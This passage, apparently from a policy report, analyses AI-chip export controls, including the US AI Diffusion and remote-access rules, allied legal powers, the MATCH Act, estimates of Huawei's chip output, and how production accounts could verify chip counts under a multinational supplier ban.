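The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is about a fifth faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a trained model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, so the H20 could match or beat the H100 at some of that work. TPP doesn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government closed this gap with a separate order requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link speeds.

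### An American rule for the whole world

Each of these rules applied only to listed countries, and chips kept reaching China through countries that were not listed, so in October 2023 the Bureau extended its licence requirement to 43 countries. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. This required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and then relaxed the requirement country by country.

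The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could receive chips without a licence. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. Every other country was in a middle group, subject to a cap. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) puts the cap at 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

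A company in the middle group could buy chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Carnegie pointed out that a buyer could multiply this allowance by setting up several shell companies. Large American cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres abroad. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

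The Diffusion Rule also restricted model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Without this restriction, a company could have trained a model at home and sent the file to a country that was not allowed the chips. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Companies could not store these weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could send them abroad only to allied-group firms that met strict security standards.

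Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. India, Israel and Poland were in that tier, and India and Israel had complained.

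These objections matter for a supplier ban that its founders hope to widen. Allies resented a ranking in which they had no say, and Carnegie noted that the rule contained no mention of countries moving up to the favoured group. The founders would avoid part of this problem by publishing the terms for joining. They would still have to explain to the Indian government why Dutch companies could buy chips freely and Indian companies could not.

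The administration had no replacement ready. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the opening that Chinese firms used abroad to the May 2025 announcement, and the government took another eighteen months to close the rental route.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The government announced its new rule on 15 November 2026, put the text on public display the next day and brought it into force on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the Bureau, had argued for a less restrictive approach, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

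Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million to companies from certain countries. These are the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau decides applications case by case. A supplier does not need a licence if the chips serve only to rank or recommend products and content and it reports the arrangement.

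A provider could try to stay below 12 million TPP by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected, by a dedicated cable or only by software, so that they operate as a single pool.

The supplier has to find out who will use the chips. Before it ships servers to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, it must learn how the centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. If the centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The supplier may also have to find out whom the customers work for. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)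 notes that the limit also covers computing power for customers from any other country if they train or supply models for a company in an embargoed one.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to provide restricted access with chips it bought for another purpose, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, which requires a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. This deadline applies to those providing "significant" computing power, but the rule doesn't define "significant", as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

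The Bureau also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau now says the rule always covered data centres where such an entity used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke it under this interpretation to report themselves. The National Law Review expects the new interpretation to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

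The rule has two weaknesses that would concern a partner government. It doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in Virginia, because the chips there have never left the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing power fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the new rule. States that sign a supplier ban would need national laws that cover services as well as goods, and several might have to pass new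 ones.

The rest of the rule covers two other ways Chinese companies could obtain computing power. One is diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to users or places their licence does not allow. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. Suppliers using this exemption must report the recipients each month, along with the model, number and TPP of the chips sent. Sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies, though the Bureau presumes that it will approve them. The Bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

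Carnegie warned in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's place on the list suggests the Bureau sees the same danger. A list of risky countries will always need additions, and the rule lets the commerce secretary make them after consulting one other senior official.

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by telling factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip. They could drop the presumption if the Bureau had approved the designer, if the designer met the criteria to count as "authorized", or if a trusted factory or packaging company vouched for the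 finished chip's characteristics.

The November rule largely removes the option of vouching for a chip when its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country of concern. It also requires a licence for restricted chips going to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israel-based designers, which cannot become authorised and must already have individual approval.

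The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its restriction on model weights. The United States now has no export control that specifically covers the weights of advanced models. The data-centre limit partly fills this gap because it also counts computing power that foreign data centres provide to developers that supply models to Chinese companies. The limit does not cover developers that train their models in American data centres.

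### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit is 12,000,000 TPP and an H100 is rated at 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over it. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so the 223 B300s would fill little more than three racks. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single company buy each year without a licence.

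DeepSeek's training of V3 illustrates what a developer could do below the limit. Its 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a data centre would need a licence to rent such a cluster to a Chinese company today. But DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.79 million chip-hours. On 757 chips of the same kind, just under the limit, the same training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months instead of two. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule began to restrict weights, would take more than ten years on 757 H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

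The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs at one site but still allows training a model of V3's size, which was impressive in 2024 and is modest now. It does less to stop a company from running models it has already trained. The company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and put a separate copy of its model on each cluster. The copies would not need to work together, so the ten sites would probably not count as linked.

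### Writing limits that members can measure and change

Unlike a national rule, which has to make sense only to the officials who enforce it, a limit in a joint agreement has to mean the same thing in Washington, Seoul and The Hague. Otherwise, members will accuse each other of violations when they have only interpreted the limit differently.

Limits on machines and chips can meet this standard. Members can list the machines by model. TPP relies on the manufacturer's performance figures, but any member with a sample of the chip can test those figures and open the package to measure the dies. A January 2026 rule allows some sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, and it already requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Members of a supplier ban could run such a laboratory together.

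An agreement would still have to specify which kinds of arithmetic count. The B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000 and the B200 has 36,000, but the whole difference comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, and the two chips are about equally fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Four-bit arithmetic is used mainly for running models, so a TPP limit meant to slow training would overstate the B300's advantage. TPP understated the H20's capability because it doesn't account for the chip's fast memory. Separate limits for arithmetic and memory speed would make both errors less likely.

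Remote access is much harder to measure. Whether a data centre exceeds 12 million TPP depends on who its customers are, who owns those customers and whether its sites are linked. Under the November rule, this information goes to American exporters and the Bureau, and no other government has a right to see it. A joint limit would need auditors whom every member trusts and a common format for customer records. It would also have to apply inside member countries, because South Korea is unlikely to make its cloud companies turn away Chinese customers who can then rent the same chips in Virginia.

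Members also have to be able to change the limits quickly. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule, and the US government took a year to respond. Journalists reported Nvidia's plans for the H20 within weeks of the October 2023 rule, and the government took almost eighteen months to restrict it. The government could act alone in both cases, and an agreement that needed the consent of several governments would probably have been slower.

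One remedy is to learn about redesigns before they go on sale. The gray zone of 2023 required notice of chips close to the limit, but a company can design a chip to fall just outside the zone, as happened with the H20. Members could instead require notice of every new data-centre chip, since only a few firms design them. The agreement could then let a technical committee hold back a new chip for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while members decided whether to restrict it. The United States has a similar power, which it used on the H20: it can require a licence for a particular product by writing to the company, without first changing the general rule.

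The limits could also change automatically on a schedule. Carnegie proposed that countries in the middle group could make small purchases without a licence, up to a limit that would start at about 300 H100-equivalents and double each year for three years as chips improved. A rising limit suits an allowance for ordinary commerce, but a limit on training might have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Nobody can predict how fast that will happen well enough to write the rate into a treaty.

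Members could also use the power to hold back a chip to hurt commercial rivals. South Korea's memory makers and America's chip designers would lose money during any delay, and a member with a rival product might vote to prolong it. Members could reduce this risk by making the hold expire unless the joint laboratory found that the chip exceeded a published limit.

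## Reaching producers that do not join

A single state can deny an item to non-members if its firms are the only source. Otherwise, denying it requires a coalition of every state whose firms could supply it.

### The smallest coalition

The table applies this test to the main stages of production. Immersion machines are the most capable deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns.

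| Item | Main suppliers and share | Smallest coalition that can deny it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Advanced immersion DUV machines | ASML and Nikon, almost 100% | Netherlands, Japan |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, about 90%; Samsung and Intel, most of the rest | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, almost 100% | South Korea, United States |
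| Advanced packaging | TSMC, by far the largest; Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |

The five states in the table could together deny every item. Taiwan alone could not deny fabrication, despite TSMC's 90% share of leading-edge capacity. The four large American designers use only about 11% of the total, so the roughly 10% outside TSMC could in theory make almost as many AI chips as they order today. Samsung and Intel would need years to take over that work, but an agreement meant to last would have to account for them.

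A smaller coalition could stop a country from assembling modern AI chips. South Korea and the United States could do it by withholding HBM, if the country had no stockpile and no HBM maker of its own.

Packaging gives members less power over China than TSMC's lead in it suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's packaging process at a comparable scale or yield. But according to Epoch AI, China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms like JCET and Tongfu for decades. If members refused to package chips for producers outside the agreement, they would stop a chip designer in Brazil but affect Huawei much less.

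### How American law reaches foreign firms

The United States already enforces part of such a ban alone, through the foreign direct product rule. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how broad the rule has become. The rule covers even foreign goods made on equipment that American technology produced. In December 2024, the government extended it to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. A chip counts as American if it was made on American machines, as almost every chip in the world is.

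Suppose a South Korean company builds a machine for etching circuit patterns into wafers and wants to sell it to a restricted Chinese factory. The machine contains a control chip that TSMC made in Taiwan on American equipment. That one chip brings the whole machine under American law, so the company needs a US licence even though the machine never enters the United States. If the company ships without a licence, the US government can fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

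The December 2024 update also covered HBM that South Korean firms sell from South Korea, which had no equivalent control. The United States raised the possibility of an exemption if South Korea adopted its own control. It has been more patient with the Dutch and Japanese machine makers, which are still regulated mainly by their own governments.

The rule would help the United States act against a foreign firm that broke a joint ban. But it would be a poor basis for the ban, because one member's officials would license another member's exports. It also gives foreign firms a reason to design products without American parts. After the October 2022 controls, an American official conceded that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join.

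### What the allies can do under their own laws

CSIS found that every ally it studied could put chips and chipmaking machines on its own control list. None had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Their other powers vary:

- **The Netherlands** relies on Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used it for chipmaking machines in June 2023. EU export law provides no blacklist of buyers, so member states have to use sanctions against a particular company.
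- **Japan** added 23 types of chipmaking machine to its controls in 2023 under a trade law of 1949. Its list of restricted buyers covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and it does not presume that it will deny a licence.
- **South Korea** can restrict buyers, though less freely than the United States. It has also used a law on industrial secrets to stop firms from transferring technology to China, mainly to protect Korean companies from competition.
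- **Taiwan** comes closest to the American approach. It has some controls on advanced chips that apply to all of China, and it restricts its citizens and firms from helping the Chinese chip industry.

A national export control that does not apply abroad can fail if a company moves production to another country. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. ASML could not move its assembly lines so easily, but Samsung and SK Hynix already run memory factories in China, and a South Korean export law alone would not cover HBM if they started making it there.

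Slow coordination has also given China time to buy machines before controls took effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their machine controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking machines that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan.

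The largest remaining difference between American and allied controls is in servicing. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still service machines there, even ones their governments would no longer let them sell.

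The allies also still allow older immersion DUV machines into China, though not the newest models, if the buyer does not use them for advanced production. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung cites industry experts who claim that these older machines can make Huawei's AI chips. The chips use a "7-nanometre" process, a label for a generation of manufacturing that TSMC passed long ago. If the experts are right, the control depends on the buyer's promise not to use the machines for advanced production.

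### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. As Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains, the bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. It would also set a presumption of denial for sales, spare parts and servicing for any factory of five named Chinese companies: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing controls focus on individual factories, so a company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, a problem lawmakers raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

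The US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls. If that failed, it would impose the controls through the foreign direct product rule. The deadline would put pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments, but it would also give Chinese factories five months to stockpile machines and parts, as they did in 2023.

In July lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, and China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the measure needed to enter the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. By then negotiators had softened the servicing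 clause, so that ASML and Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to ask for generous permissions.

Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. Some expect China's most advanced machines to stop working within a year without foreign support. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire service engineers in China who could stay and work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion machine needs a new laser when the old one wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. The bill does not make clear whether these companies could still supply China. If they could not, a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply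 the lasers instead. A supplier ban would therefore need to name the makers of critical parts as well as cover the companies that assemble the machines.

### How much computing power China makes

China is the only likely non-member that already makes AI chips in large numbers. Huawei designs the leading Chinese series, Ascend, and increasingly relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to fabricate the chips. Many earlier Ascends contained dies that TSMC made for Huawei through an intermediary. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia.

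Memory determines which chips Huawei can build. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory than HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 restrictions or obtained from smugglers. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, which have faster memory; 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

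Other estimates differ widely. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in a deliberately aggressive one. The higher figure is worth considering because earlier forecasts were too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and McGuire treated 800,000 from Huawei as an extreme assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000.

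These counts overstate China's position, because each chip is weaker. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, or 0.505 of an H100. A 910C is worth about 0.79 of an H100. Epoch AI's central estimate then works out as:

(1,070,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.79) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei makes 3.8% as much. The low case in the table counts only the chips with Chinese HBM. The next row adds the 950PRs, whose slower memory probably comes from China too. The high case uses McGuire's figure of two million chips, which he divides equally between the 910C and the 950.

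| Case for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese memory of any kind | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Central: all sources of memory | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| High: aggressive output | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 5.6% |

Cambricon and other Chinese designers add to these totals. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, as Epoch AI assumes, China's total output would be about 7% of Nvidia's in the high case. Google, AMD and Amazon add to the non-Chinese supply.

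The practical gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

A few per cent of Nvidia's output is still a great deal of computing power. The chips in the low case could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold, in about 24 days if they formed one cluster and ran at 40% of their top speed, or in about seven weeks at 20%. The coalition can keep China far behind, but it can't keep Chinese training runs below that threshold without China's consent.

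### Memory limits China now, and machines will limit it later

HBM is the component that currently limits Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC has more capacity than Huawei needs: its advanced lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and Ascend production needs at most 20,000.

Low yields do not change this conclusion. *China AI Chips*, by the consultancy ChoZan, reports that only 20–40% of the dies from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, against more than 80% for a competitive factory. The figure for SMIC is unconfirmed. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each chip needs two. Even at SMIC's reported yields, 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for 3.4 to 6.7 million chips a year, while Chinese HBM would be enough for only 240,000.

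Rising prices are further evidence of this. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Chinese AI chips became 20–50% more expensive within two months because HBM was scarce. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to the business site Inc. Russia. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate of total 950DT output in 2026.

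CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to end the shortage. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and Huawei had not named the source of the memory in its new chips. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. Chinese HBM output should still grow fast. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

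On that forecast, the shortage eases around 2028, but Huawei remains far behind. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 its lead in HBM shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9 times, so its total lead is still about 100 times. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce around one million H100-equivalents that year. Smuggled memory could raise that total, but even ten times the domestic supply would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

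After 2028 the main limit would be the performance of each chip, which depends heavily on lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC has to expose a wafer several times to print patterns that an EUV machine can print in one exposure, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Epoch AI expects China to develop its own EUV machines only after 2030. Even with very optimistic assumptions about memory, it calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028, though more than half of what Nvidia makes today.

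Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans the first Ascend chip of this kind for 2030. The technique requires machines that join the layers with tiny copper contacts, and export controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. EV Group, another important maker, is Austrian, so the five-state coalition could not deny Huawei these machines unless Austria or the EU joined.

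### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

A ban gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which could help build an industry that ends the coalition's leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because Chinese laboratories adapt to the shortage. It points to DeepSeek, which built competitive models with less computing power. Analysts expect domestic suppliers to take 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Those sales pay for research and give Huawei demanding users who find faults in its software, as Nvidia's customers once did for Nvidia.

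Chung replies that Beijing would almost certainly have pursued its own chip industry anyway. China created a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, which gives his claim some support. But a government that already wants self-sufficiency can still work harder for it under threat. *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credits American restrictions with adding urgency.

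The shortage is better evidence against the objection. Huawei has raised its prices and still can't fill its orders, so a customer who switches from Nvidia lengthens the queue without increasing output, which would require HBM and better machines. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Global Times that advanced manufacturing was still a key area where China lagged. The newspaper has every reason to emphasise progress, which makes the admission more credible.

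High prices can pay for new factories, however, so demand may matter more in the 2030s than it does now. The risk also varies by product. According to ChinaTalk, China's etching machines and its deposition machines, which add thin layers of material to a wafer, are already at or near the standard for advanced chips. A tighter ban on foreign versions would mostly bring the Chinese makers new customers. In lithography, China has not shown that it can replace ASML's immersion machines in volume production, let alone its EUV machines. Members would keep the most leverage by concentrating their controls on lithography machines and parts.

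Selling chips to China would not preserve the lead either. McGuire, who supports the controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the sale would supply more than three times the central estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. Even if the ban brought Chinese self-sufficiency forward by a year or two, China would probably have less computing power this decade than if it could buy freely.

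### Chinese chips in other countries

A ban joined only by today's suppliers does not cover chips that China sells abroad, though China has sold few so far. The Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said the company planned no large-scale exports because it could not meet demand at home. He did not rule out limited sales to countries with an urgent need. Inc. Russia mentions Malaysia and Egypt as markets under consideration. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

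Even limited exports could weaken the ban. A tenth of Huawei's output in the central case is 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap of 50,000 for a middle-group country. Just 1,500 Ascend 950s would reach the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP. A government that disliked the coalition's conditions could therefore build a modest national programme with a small share of China's production.

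Members could refuse to supply chips to any country that installed Chinese ones outside the agreed system. Most governments would comply as long as Nvidia's chips are much better and Huawei's are scarce. The threat would become less effective as CXMT's production grew, and it would push some countries towards China permanently.

How long the coalition can deny computing power therefore depends on the buyer. It can keep most of the world short of AI chips until about 2028, when China may have enough to export in quantity. Refusing to sell HBM should hold Huawei back until about then too. The lithography controls should keep Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and possibly longer if members also restrict the bonding machines. None of these measures would stop China from making the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents a year that it can probably produce with its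 own memory today. Members could limit that production only through an agreement with China.

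## Counting chips at the factory and finding undeclared ones

Members of a supplier ban would have to count the AI chips their factories make and find undeclared chips made earlier. New chips are much easier to count because they pass through a few factories that the members control, while older chips may be anywhere.

### The production account

A production account records everything that enters and leaves each stage of manufacture. At every stage, opening stock plus deliveries, minus what the plant passed on or scrapped, must equal closing stock.

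Counting starts when a factory begins a batch of wafers. Each wafer holds dozens of logic dies, and the factory tests them and discards the faulty ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the share of good dies, called the yield, at 50–85% for advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. The good dies go to a packaging plant, along with HBM stacks from the memory makers. TSMC's mature packaging process succeeds 95–99% of the time. When it fails, the plant must discard the dies and memory already attached. The finished chips go to the companies that build servers, which can confirm how many they received.

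The stages fit together in one formula:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Inspectors would use the number of wafers to estimate how many chips were made, then compare the result with what the producer declared. Epoch AI does a version of this calculation in reverse, working out from chip sales how many wafers designers must have used.

Anyone checking the count would have to follow batches through the factory. Epoch AI assumes that about 77% of the wafers used for one quarter's chips were ready the quarter before, so when output is rising, wafer and chip totals for the same quarter won't match even if the factory reports both accurately. Checkers would also have to count unsold stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, and leaving them out would have made them look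 smuggled.

An imaginary chip with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks shows how the account can be used to detect a lie. Each wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, and 96% of packages succeed. A factory that finishes 50,000 wafers gets 2.1 million good dies, enough for 1,050,000 packages. The packaging plant uses 8.4 million HBM stacks and produces 1,008,000 finished chips and 42,000 ruined packages.

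Suppose the producer declares only 900,000 chips and sells the other 108,000 in secret. Inspectors have counted the wafers, so the producer hides the gap by claiming that only 62.5% of the dies worked. That is an ordinary yield, and an inspector who had only the wafer count would have no reason to object. Inspectors can detect the false claim by checking it against the other counts.

| Count | Who keeps the record | Actual number | Number that fits the declaration | Gap |
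|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers finished | Chip factory | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| HBM stacks delivered | Memory makers | 8,400,000 | 7,500,000 | 900,000 |
| Packages started | Packaging plant | 1,050,000 | 937,500 | 112,500 |

The producer could change its story and blame packaging, but then 150,000 packages must have failed, which would put the yield below 86%. Inspectors would ask to see the failed packages, and the plant has only 42,000.

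The memory count is the most valuable because it comes from companies other than TSMC, in other countries. TSMC fabricates and packages most AI chips, so a dishonest manager there might alter both the wafer and packaging records. To hide the memory, that manager would also need an accomplice at SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

Wafers are the easiest thing to hide. Making the 108,000 secret chips takes about 5,400 wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished nearly a million advanced wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Most were for phones, computers and other products, so a factory could label a few thousand AI wafers as something else.

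### What a 1% error means

A 1% error in counting Nvidia's expected 2026 output would be 59,000 chips, or 230,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice what Huawei can build this year with Chinese HBM. A single cluster of these chips, running at 40% of its top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than two weeks.

A producer could create such an error by reporting a packaging yield of 95% when it had achieved 96%. Both figures are normal, so the comparison in the table would not expose the false report. Cheating is even easier to hide with a new product, because nobody yet knows its normal yield. TSMC's newer packaging process, which it introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, started with lower yields than its mature process and then improved.

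Inspectors therefore can't calculate the final figure from yields. They have to count individual chips, record each one's serial number, and see the ruined packages before the plant destroys them. Chips are easier to count exactly than nuclear material, which plants often handle as liquid or powder and can measure only approximately. The formula is still useful for catching omitted or invented records.

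### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Since 2019, US rules have barred Huawei from buying advanced chips made with US technology, according to MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*. TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910, but earlier reports had named SMIC as the maker of its successor, the 910B. In October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC die inside a 910B.

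Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered matching chips from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

By then Huawei had a large stock. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had received them all. SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. TSMC could use its records to settle the difference of almost a million dies, but outsiders can only choose between the two estimates.

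Huawei joins two of these dies to make a 910C. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS concluded the smaller stock was enough for about 750,000 chips, which implies that a quarter of the pairs would fail in assembly. Those chips would equal about 590,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the central estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

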